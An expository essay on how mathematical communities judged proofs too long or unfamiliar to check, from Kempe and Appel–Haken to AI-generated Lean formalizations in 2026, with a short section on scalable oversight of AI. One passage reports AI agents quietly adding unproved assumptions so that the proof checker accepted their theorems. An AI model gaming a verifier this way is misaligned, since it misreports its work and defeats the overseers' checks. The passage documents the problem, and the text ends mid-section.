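# How scientific communities judged claims their reviewers could not check

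## Why some claims are hard for reviewers to check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of computer code that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The next day the maintainers of Lean, the program that checks such code, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in their joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet fully explain why the proof worked.

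Scientists had to judge claims they could not check long before computers wrote proofs. A community must decide whether to publish such a claim and whether to build on it. Here, "reviewers" means everyone who makes these decisions, including journal referees, prize committees and any reader who intends to use the result. Evidence on how well reviewers have done comes from case histories, surveys, citation records, experiments on referees, theory and, since 2026, the reception of AI-written mathematics.

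### Length, unfamiliar ideas and lack of access

Some claims involve too many steps for a reviewer to check, even though each step is within the reviewer's competence. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the project generated 13 million lines of code in 11 days. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read them all.

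Unfamiliar ideas are a different obstacle, and even a short paper can contain them. The reviewer must first learn the ideas, which may take months or years, and must decide whether to spend that time before knowing whether the claim is right. Dividing the work among colleagues helps with a long argument, but much less when none of them knows the subject. Length and unfamiliarity often occur together. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann proof drew on practically all the number theory of the past 50 years, in every branch; few people know that much of the field.

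Reviewers may also lack access to the data, apparatus or skill behind a claim. A reader of an experimental paper sees a description of a measurement and has to take the measurement itself on trust. Access can be a problem even in mathematics, where the whole argument is there to read. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London to look at its code for Fermat's Last Theorem. According to his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), his own machine ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen the code run. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check went through. He depended for access on the party whose claim he was examining, as reviewers of this kind of work often do.

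### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong claim (a false acceptance) or reject or ignore a correct one (a false rejection).

Reviewers can accept a flawed proof even when they have the full text and plenty of time. In *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, a discussion among Lean users, Fabricius (2021) reported that an Indian expert committee had spent a year on an open review of an earlier claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had found it correct. Another participant, Patrick Massot, replied that, as he understood it, there was nothing to check because people had known the error for years.

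False rejection is harder to notice, and it is tempting when most claims are wrong. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. A mathematician who rejected them all unread would have been right almost every time, but would also have rejected the one that mattered. If one claim in a hundred is correct, a policy of refusing everything is right 99 percent of the time but useless, because it never finds the correct claim.

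A single accuracy figure tells us little about a reviewing system unless we also know the share of wrong claims that reviewers accept and the share of right claims that they reject. A stricter standard leads reviewers to accept fewer wrong claims but also to reject more right ones. To reduce both errors, reviewers need better grounds for their judgments.

### Five grounds for a judgment

The most demanding ground for judging a claim is a *direct check*, in which the reviewer follows the whole argument or analysis and judges each step. All three obstacles make this difficult. Even an author can find a direct check insufficient. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, was not entirely sure of a proof of his own that he thought might be his most important. In December 2020 he publicly said it was important to have the proof checked by computer, and Lean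 later confirmed the result.

A *certificate* is evidence that accompanies a claim and that a reviewer can check without understanding how the claim was found. Suppose a stranger claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and supplies the numbers 83 and 97. Multiplying them gives 8,051, which proves the claim regardless of the stranger's honesty or method. A certificate supports only the exact claim it accompanies. Many claims have no certificate, such as the claim that a drug is safe, which no short calculation can show.

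In *replication*, others try to get the same result with their own materials or data. They need not understand why the result holds, but they need equipment, money and skill, and if they fail, it may be unclear whether the original claim or the repeat was at fault. Rerunning someone else's check on another computer partly resembles replication. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged such a rerun within hours of Alpöge's announcement. A rerun protects against a faulty machine or a false report of success, but it uses the same code, so it is not an independent route to the theorem.

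*Testimony* means accepting a claim because a person or group judged reliable vouches for it. The Indian committee's verdict, for example, was testimony to everyone outside the committee. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede observe that mathematicians prize proof because it gives them a reason to believe that does not depend on testimony, since anyone can in principle check it. In practice, they add, mathematicians trust one another for tools from fields they do not know. A reviewer who relies on testimony must still judge the expert.

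A certificate can make it unnecessary to judge the people behind a claim. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, said in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians love it most for letting them work with people they have never met.

The last ground is *success in later use*, when a theory's predictions come true or engineers build something on it that works. This can persuade people who never understood the original argument, but it is slow, and heavy use does not always test the theory. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. A contradiction in any of them would have refuted the hypothesis. None turned up, but mathematicians did not regard that as a proof.

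### What referees do and what counts as a proof

Most judgments rest partly on checking and partly on trust. Journal refereeing is an example. An editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually unpaid and often anonymous, who report on whether the work is sound, new and important. They recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. Referees of an experimental paper judge whether the methods could support the conclusion but seldom repeat the experiment. Referees of a mathematical paper try to follow the proof but may skim parts that look routine and trust the author there. For a major result, Yates writes, the wider community usually takes months to check the argument.

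De Toffoli and Duede describe ordinary published proofs in mathematics as full of gaps and tacit assumptions, and quite often containing small mistakes. The standard explanation of why such proofs can still establish a theorem is that someone could, in principle, expand them into formal proofs, in which every definition, rule and inference is explicit. On this view, an ordinary proof is an argument good enough to convince experts that the formal version exists. Its reliability also depends on people reading it after publication, so a proof that few can read loses much of this protection against errors.

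### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, after a person or an AI has written every step as code. Lean is the one most mathematicians use. Rewriting a statement and its proof as code is called formalization, and it used to be very slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. By 2026, AI could formalize large proofs in days.

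In Lean the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. Buzzard illustrates the difference with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. With the letters changed, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The first line names a statement "Fermat". The second means that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is greater than 2, then xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ. The code compiles, meaning Lean processes it without an error. Yet the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does no harm, since no proof of a false statement will compile. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If "k > 2" were changed to "k < 0", the statement would be true simply because no natural number is below zero. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and a careless reader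 might believe that Fermat's theorem had a new proof.

A person who knows both Lean and the subject still has to read the statement. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people with a claimed proof, requires an expert to confirm the statement as part of verification unless Mathlib already contains it. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported it the year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have changed the statement to fit the proof. Reading a statement can also take a long time. Buzzard cites a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

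The proof goes to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that does the final checking and has to be trusted. A sound kernel will reject an invalid step even if whoever wrote the code was careless, dishonest or a machine. But kernels have had bugs, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that some of them allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that the usual defence is to export the proof and run it through several checkers that different people wrote, in the hope that they don't all share a bug. In 2026, after AI models had become good at finding such bugs, he built a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

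All this establishes that a theorem is true but doesn't explain why. Twelve days after the Riemann announcement, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation for human readers that still lacked one necessary bound.

### Why the question now concerns AI

AI developers have a version of the reviewer's problem. They train models partly by judging whether the models' output is correct or safe, and those judgments become unreliable once a model can do things its supervisors cannot follow. Research on *scalable oversight* seeks methods that let people supervise AI correctly on tasks where the AI is more capable than they are. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2022) noted that the problem was awkward to study because no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Four years later Alpöge, an expert in the field, said Claude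 had left him behind near the end of the Riemann proof.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has proposed the history of science as a guide for training AI. In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he argues that overseers want AI systems to produce truths that no human can yet verify, and that societies have long managed to find truths nobody knew beforehand. He pairs four mechanisms with ways of training AI. He compares experiments and practical results to rewarding a model for outcomes that people can test, and peer review to training a model to satisfy a grader. He compares researchers who work on a problem for years in good faith and share what they find to letting a model think for a long time and then training it on what it learned. Finally, he compares markets, which pay people for being right early, to rewarding accurate forecasts.

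Hubinger is most doubtful about peer review. He thinks that pressure to please reviewers led researchers in several disciplines to adjust their statistics until they had a publishable result. He makes a partial exception for mathematics, where he considers progress easy to check. That is true of proofs that come with a certificate, but a proof that has to persuade human readers can be as hard to judge as any claim in science. Readers of the post also questioned how the model would apply to philosophy, which has few outcomes to test.

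### What case histories cannot show

Much of the evidence about reviewers comes from case histories, and the known cases are those that somebody eventually settled. They exclude false claims that were accepted and are still believed, as well as correct claims that were rejected and never revived, which have usually been forgotten. Fewer recent errors than old ones are known because there has been less time to find them. Historians also prefer to write about dramatic reversals rather than papers that referees handled correctly and promptly.

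We cannot calculate error rates from case histories. Suppose historians know of ten false acceptances in some field. The field made 20 such errors if later scientists uncover half of them, but 200 if they uncover only one in twenty, and we can't tell which from the ten histories. We would also need a count of all the wrong claims that reviewers faced, including those they quietly and correctly rejected, and hardly anyone keeps one.

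Experiments can avoid the difficulty by using questions whose answers are already known. The 2022 Anthropic study proposed tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the AI of the day fail, so that the specialists' answers can be used to identify everyone else's mistakes. But the participants work on a staged problem, usually for a short time and with little at stake. Case histories describe real communities with careers and money involved, and they can show what reviewers looked at, what misled them and what finally changed their minds.

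The same problem affects even comparisons of simple counts. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson observed that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed retraction, while several without them had. This is good evidence for certificates, but it does not show the error rate of the uncertified papers, because a paper is retracted only after someone finds a mistake.

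## Case histories of proofs too long for a person to check

### The four-color theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was coloring a map of the counties of England when he noticed that four colors were enough to give neighboring counties different colors. He asked his brother Frederick whether this was true of every map, as Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Two regions count as neighbors if they share a stretch of border, not just a point.

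Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a mistake that he could not repair. Later proofs of the theorem still build on Kempe's method.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colors and took one with as few countries as possible. We may assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner, and we count the sea around the map as a country. Let n₂ be the number of countries with two neighbors, n₃ the number with three, and so on. A formula of Euler's then gives

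4n₂ + 3n₃ + 2n₄ + n₅ − n₇ − 2n₈ − … = 12

The left side can be positive only if some country has five neighbors or fewer. Countries with two, three, four or five neighbors therefore form an *unavoidable set*, meaning every such map contains at least one.

A *reducible configuration* is an arrangement of countries that the smallest map that needs five colors cannot contain. A country with three neighbors is a simple example. Merging it into one of its neighbors leaves a map with one country fewer, so four colors are enough. When the country is put back, its neighbors use at most three colors, which leaves one for it, so the original map did not need five.

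A country with four neighbors is harder to color because the neighbors may use all four colors, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Kempe started at the red neighbor and followed every chain of red and green countries from it. If no chain reached the green neighbor, he could swap red and green along the chains, which freed red for the middle country. If a chain did reach the green neighbor, it formed a loop with the middle country and cut the blue neighbor off from the yellow one, so he could swap blue and yellow on one side of the loop.

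In his attempted proof of the four-color theorem, Kempe sometimes needed two color swaps for a country with five neighbors. Either swap worked alone, but the first could break the loop of countries that made the second safe. Heawood drew a map on which this happened. Kempe's paper was short enough for any mathematician to check, but the error went unnoticed for 11 years.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois completed a proof of the four-color theorem in 1976. Kempe's earlier argument had failed for a country with five neighbors, so they replaced that case with nearly 2,000 larger clusters of countries. They had to show that this set was unavoidable and that every cluster in it was reducible. A computer checked reducibility by going through the possible colorings of the ring of countries around each cluster and testing whether each coloring could extend inward, if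 necessary after color swaps like Kempe's. A ring of 14 countries, the largest size they used, has 199,291 colorings, not counting those that differ only by a renaming of the colors. The computer work took about 1,200 hours. Appel and Haken showed that the set was unavoidable mostly by hand, in an analysis of about 10,000 cases.

Some reviewers reran the computer part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem with their own programs. The part done by hand was harder to check. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas wrote in 1997 that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified all of it. They found it easier to write a new proof on the same plan, with 633 configurations and a computer check of both parts. Their program has fewer than 3,000 lines, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009). Georges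 Gonthier of Microsoft Research used this simpler proof when he formalized the theorem in the proof assistant Coq. He finished in 2004, 28 years after Appel and Haken's announcement. His formal proof covers the programs as well as the mathematics, so nobody has to trust a special-purpose program any longer.

### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent, which is the density of a grocer's pyramid of oranges.

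Hales and Ferguson's proof of the Kepler conjecture divides space into cells, which turns a question about infinitely many balls into one about a single ball and its near neighbors. It describes each possible pattern of neighbors as a graph, a network of points and lines. One program listed every graph that a counterexample could have, about 5,000 of them. Another ruled them out one at a time by showing that the conditions on a counterexample contradicted each other. A third proved about a thousand inequalities that the argument depends on. Hales and colleagues count more than 50,000 lines of code by Hales and 137,000 by Ferguson, though much of Ferguson's code is duplicated.

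The Kepler conjecture had a bad reputation. Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, had claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to it. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's own proof to twelve referees, who worked mostly in a three-year seminar in Budapest. They tested particular assertions in detail and found each one essentially correct, but only glanced at the more than 2,000 lines of Java that produced the list of graphs. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify it. Hales wrote in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the referees "became exhausted and quit."

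The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005, and another journal published the whole proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs, under which referees examine the authors' precautions against errors but need not check the code line by line.

Spot checks of this kind can show that errors are rare, but one false step may be enough to invalidate a proof. If one of 1,000 inequalities is false and the referees check 50 at random, they will miss the false one 95 percent of the time. The panel's confidence must have rested largely on the soundness of the general approach, which its members did understand.

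In January 2003, before his proof of the Kepler conjecture was published, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize it, partly out of frustration with the referees. The project ended in 2014, after about 20 work-years, with half a million lines of code. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that verifying the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours, and that a second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

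The formal statement is short enough for a mathematician to check in minutes. It represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by their centers, and asserts that for every packing there is a constant c such that a sphere of radius r ≥ 1 contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centers. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so we divide by r³ to get the density. The result is at most π/√18 plus c/r, and the second term vanishes as r grows.

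One step of the proof was still not checked by machine. The team proved the list of graphs complete in one proof assistant, Isabelle, and did everything else in another, HOL Light. The HOL Light proof assumes that the list is complete, using a statement translated by hand from Isabelle. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another and each can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

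Most of the difficulty in classifying the finite simple groups is in proving that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Journals refereed the articles one at a time, and no referee had the job of checking that they fitted together. Other mathematicians relied on the testimony of a few leaders that they did, above all Daniel Gorenstein, who drew up a 16-step program in 1972 and declared the proof complete in 1983.

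The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was incomplete. One step dealt with quasithin groups, which are in a technical sense too small for the general methods, and it depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had never finished or published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. Specialists already knew of the problem, but many others had been citing the classification as a theorem for two decades. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon supplied another case that had been overlooked in the original proof.

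By then the people who understood the proof were growing old. Gorenstein died in 1992. He had begun a "second-generation" proof with Richard Lyons and Solomon to put the argument in one place, and Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995) described the revision as still under way. In 2015 *Scientific American* reported that aging mathematicians were racing to finish it before they died. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, by Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, last updated in 2022, credits 18 readers by name for reporting errors in the new volumes, a small number for a theorem on which so much other work depends.

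Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups looked infeasible. The odd-order theorem is an early step whose proof took 255 pages in 1963, and formalizing it took 15 people six years, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese news report. According to the same report, a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalize that theorem and three that build on it in about seven months. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math, whose agents reused some of the team's code, announced a formal proof of the whole classification. The proof took 24 days and ran to 43.1 million lines of Lean.

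Another Chinese article, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), reports that early on, the AI agents often proved a theorem by quietly adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted the result because the theorem did follow from the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on these assumptions.

The agents also found a false step in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which lets mathematicians infer what a whole group can be from certain features of its parts. Walter assumed that a particular operation, applied to any group in a certain family, always leads to another group in the family. The agents found that it can lead from PSL₂(49) to PSL₂(7), which the family excludes. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and the agents completed a new proof using ideas Solomon had published in 1976. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*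 (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem was true even though Walter's proof was flawed.

The formal proof has a weakness that Flyspeck's did not, because its statement is very long. Buzzard pointed out on his blog, Xena, that about 5,600 lines of code define the groups on the list. AI wrote those lines, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the definitions are right.

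That evidence is better against some mistakes than others. The final theorem states that every finite simple group matches one on the list. If a wrong definition left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept any proof of it. But if the list included something that was not a simple group, the theorem would still be true, but weaker than it looks. Excluding this second mistake requires proving that the listed groups are simple, which the agents did for the Monster. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, separately constructed 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proved their sizes and simplicity. Comparing the two sets of definitions would be a useful check, and much easier for a person than reading 43 million lines.

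### The arguments of 1979 and what happened to them

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had changed what they meant by a proof when they accepted Appel and Haken's. Traditionally, a person could survey a proof from beginning to end, but nobody had surveyed this one. Mathematicians believed the computer's part because they believed that the machine had worked properly and the program was right. Tymoczko held that these are beliefs about the physical world, like a physicist's trust in an instrument, and that computer proof therefore brought experiment into mathematics.

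Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars with a mathematician called Simon, whose genius impresses everyone. At first Simon writes out his proofs. Later he only reports that he has verified a result, and the Martians accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form. We may have better reasons to trust the computer, but we are still accepting a result on trust without having read a proof.

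Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, mathematicians had gained a new way of checking proofs, but the concept of proof had not changed. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that ordinary proofs already depend on experience, since anyone who does a long multiplication on paper relies on their memory and handwriting.

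The replies weaken Tymoczko's claim that something wholly new had happened, but he was right that mathematicians now had to trust a machine. Formalization still requires that trust, but shifts it from programs that one team wrote for one theorem to a small kernel that many people use and test, such as HOL Light's, which is a few hundred lines long.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against the many colleagues who hoped to prove computer programs correct. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they wrote, because colleagues discuss it, referees read it, and others use it, generalize it and find new proofs. A proof on paper persuades nobody by itself. They argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would read them, so this process would never begin. Lipton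 had seen the process at Yale, where, he recalled in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), Haken came to explain the four-color proof to a full room.

Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that an election cannot decide which. This is true, but it does not tell a reader which theorems to believe. Later experience has provided a stronger objection. Researchers have since proved the correctness of CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, and of seL4, the core of an operating system. Hardly anyone has read CompCert's proof, yet it made the program more reliable. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 bugs to their developers. They found no errors in the parts of CompCert covered by the proof, though they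 found some in other parts.

The social process can also miss a mistake like Walter's, in the proof of a true theorem. Mathematicians who use a false theorem often enough may run into a contradiction, but using a true theorem with a bad proof gives them no reason to look at the proof again. Forty years of use therefore did little to test Walter's argument. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis have a stronger case about definitions, which people who know the subject still have to read and discuss.

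### What the referees caught and missed

Only Heawood found the error in Kempe's proof of the four color theorem, and he found it after publication. The referees of Appel and Haken's proof missed at least one significant error in the part done by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, a master's student in Aachen, found it in 1981 after checking about 40 percent of that part. Appel and Haken corrected it in a 1989 book, along with several errors that other readers had found. Gonthier formalized a later proof rather than theirs, so nobody knows how many errors a complete check of the original would have found.

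The Kepler referees were right that the approach would work, but they missed an incomplete argument in the proof of the text's most difficult estimate. Hales and colleagues found it while rewriting the proof for Flyspeck, and they call it the most significant error the project uncovered. They also corrected hundreds of small ones. The Java program that the referees had only glanced at contained a bug. By luck, the original calculation never reached the faulty code, but the bug caused the program to miss two graphs in an early draft of the revised proof. The team formalized a heavily rewritten proof, so the 1998 version has still not been shown to be free of errors.

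Specialists found the largest gap in the classification themselves, but only after Gorenstein had announced that the proof was complete. Referees had missed Walter's false step, and the 2004 proof that closed the quasithin gap also contained a false lemma. According to 机器之心, the lemma asserted that two quantities were equal, but the agents found a group for which one was 1 when it should have been 2. Axiom could replace the equation with an inequality, but also had to rework a later argument that had used the equation. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many misprints and other minor errors.

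Around 1980, Aschbacher argued that the classification almost certainly contained errors, but that each was so likely to be repairable that the theorem was almost certainly true. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without making mistakes. His conclusion about the theorem was right, but his argument works only if the risk from each error is very small. If a proof contains 34 independent errors and each has a 1 percent chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal is about 29 percent. Axiom repaired or avoided every error it found. For Walter's step, the agents first proved a new theorem, and Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that did not need it.

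## Case histories of proofs that few experts could follow

Readers of the Kepler proof and the classification of finite simple groups understood the methods but could not get through all the steps. Other proofs are hard because the author has worked alone for years with unfamiliar ideas. Often only the author can teach those ideas to the reviewers who are judging the claim.

### Ramanujan's letter to Hardy

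In January 1913, Srinivasa Ramanujan, a 25-year-old clerk in Madras without a degree, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about 120 mathematical statements with hardly any proofs. According to the novelist C. P. Snow, a friend of Hardy's, two other English mathematicians had already returned similar letters from him without comment.

Hardy described how he judged the letter in a lecture at Harvard in 1936. He looked first for formulas he recognized, and found a few. He then tried to prove two formulas for integrals, a subject in which he was an expert, and managed it with more trouble than he had expected. Others defeated him completely. One of these gives an exact value for a fraction that goes on forever. With q = e^(−2π), it reads

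1/(1 + q/(1 + q²/(1 + q³/(1 + …)))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) · e^(2π/5)

Anyone can calculate that both sides of the formula are about 0.998136. A made-up formula would almost certainly fail this test, although passing it is not a proof. Hardy decided that the formulas he could not prove must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He also considered fraud, but thought that great mathematicians were more common than swindlers of such skill.

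Hardy used the statements he could test to decide how far to trust Ramanujan on the rest. This works only if the rest are of the same kind. Ramanujan's letter also contained formulas for the number of primes up to a given size, which were much less accurate than he believed. Numerical tests would not have helped much, because the formulas agree well with the true counts for small numbers. Hardy wrote back asking for proofs, and in 1914 he brought Ramanujan to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt of the University of Illinois later worked through the more than 3,000 results in Ramanujan's notebooks, in five volumes published between 1985 and 1998, and found only a handful of serious errors.

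### De Branges in Leningrad

Louis de Branges of Purdue University had a worse reputation than an unknown clerk, because he had announced proofs before that turned out to be wrong. In early 1984 he sent colleagues the typescript of a book of 385 pages that ended with a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. The conjecture, from 1916, is about functions of the form

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that never send two points of the disk |z| < 1 to the same place. It states that the size of aₙ is at most n. Mathematicians had proved this only up to n = 6. De Branges came from a different field from the specialists in the conjecture, and few of them wanted to read a whole book in his language to find what would probably be another mistake.

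One doubtful-looking step of the proof required that certain sums of special functions never be negative. De Branges asked a Purdue colleague, Walter Gautschi, to test this by computer, and it held in every case Gautschi tried. Gautschi then telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on such functions, who recognized the inequality as a theorem that he and George Gasper, neither of whom had a stake in the conjecture, had published in 1976.

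De Branges spent that spring in Leningrad on an exchange program and presented his proof to a seminar at the Steklov Institute whose members knew the conjecture well. One of them, Isaak Milin, had proposed a stronger conjecture, which de Branges's argument also proved. Over a series of long sessions, they confirmed the argument and helped him rewrite it using methods that specialists already knew. The version he published in 1985 is 16 pages long. Nobody could have known without working through the typescript that most of its difficulty came from its mathematical language.

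De Branges did not receive the same attention again, despite his success. In 2004 he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but specialists have not accepted it.

### Wiles and the question he could not answer

Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Cambridge in June 1993, after seven years of mostly secret work. He had confided in Nicholas Katz, a colleague at Princeton. That spring he had explained much of the proof to Katz in lectures that they disguised as a graduate course, and Katz had noticed nothing wrong.

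After the announcement, the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided the manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees, and Katz received the part he had already heard Wiles present. As a referee he had to understand every line, and he emailed Wiles questions through the summer. Wiles answered most of them quickly, but in late August Katz asked one that Wiles could not answer. The proof needed an upper bound on the size of a certain group, and the method Wiles had built to supply it did not work in all the cases he needed. Katz had not noticed this gap when he first heard the argument.

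Wiles acknowledged the problem publicly in December 1993 and asked a former student, Richard Taylor, to help him in January 1994. In September 1994 he saw that he could get the bound by returning to a method he had abandoned years earlier. The final proof appeared in 1995 in two papers totaling 129 pages. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude formalized it in 2026.

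Finding the gap in Wiles's proof took about two months, and closing it took a year. Wiles and Katz never disagreed about whether the gap existed. It did not affect the rest of the proof, so other number theorists could keep learning and using Wiles's new methods while he looked for a repair.

### Perelman and the teams that wrote out his proof

Grigori Perelman of St. Petersburg posted three papers on the internet between November 2002 and July 2003, 68 pages in all, and never sent them to a journal. They sketched a proof of the Poincaré conjecture of 1904. According to the conjecture, a finite three-dimensional space with no edge can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point.

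Perelman used the Ricci flow, an equation that evens out the curvature of a space somewhat as heat spreads through a metal bar. Richard Hamilton had introduced it in 1982 and spent two decades studying the points where the space pinches and the equation breaks down, so specialists knew exactly which obstacles a proof had to overcome. A theorem in Perelman's first paper ruled out a kind of collapse that had blocked Hamilton, and specialists could check and use that theorem without judging the rest of the proof.

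In April 2003 Perelman lectured in the United States and answered questions for several weeks. He then went home and gradually withdrew from mathematics, but by then others knew enough to continue without him. By the summer of 2006, three pairs of mathematicians had written out the proof in detail, producing roughly a thousand pages in total: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian. Kleiner and Lott reported some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but no serious problem that Perelman's methods could not fix. In August 2006 the International Mathematical Union awarded Perelman a Fields Medal, which he refused.

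### Heegner's neglected proof

In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German radio engineer and schoolteacher without a university post, published a solution to Gauss's class number one problem. The problem is to find every d for which the number system built from √−d has unique factorization, meaning that its numbers factor into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. The system built from √−5 lacks this property because 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Nine values of d work: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot had shown in 1934 that there could be at most one more, and Heegner's paper proved that there was none.

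Specialists thought Heegner's proof had a gap. He relied on an old textbook by Heinrich Weber, who had not fully proved everything in it, and the paper was hard to read. But nobody seems to have set out the supposed gap in print, so Heegner had no precise objection to answer before he died in 1965.

Alan Baker and Harold Stark published separate proofs in 1966 and 1967, and mathematicians accepted both. Stark then went back to Heegner's paper and found that its argument closely resembled his own. In 1969 he showed that the gap was small and that methods from Weber's time could fill it. Max Deuring and Bryan Birch also concluded that Heegner had been right. The mistaken rejection had lasted about 15 years, and it ended only because others solved the problem and one of them chose to reexamine Heegner's work.

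### Voevodsky's two mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, found that readers can be just as careless in the other direction. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, which record the points of a space, the paths between them, the deformations between paths, the deformations between those deformations, and so on. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly, which makes calculations much easier. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids could represent every space, if one ignores continuous deformation.

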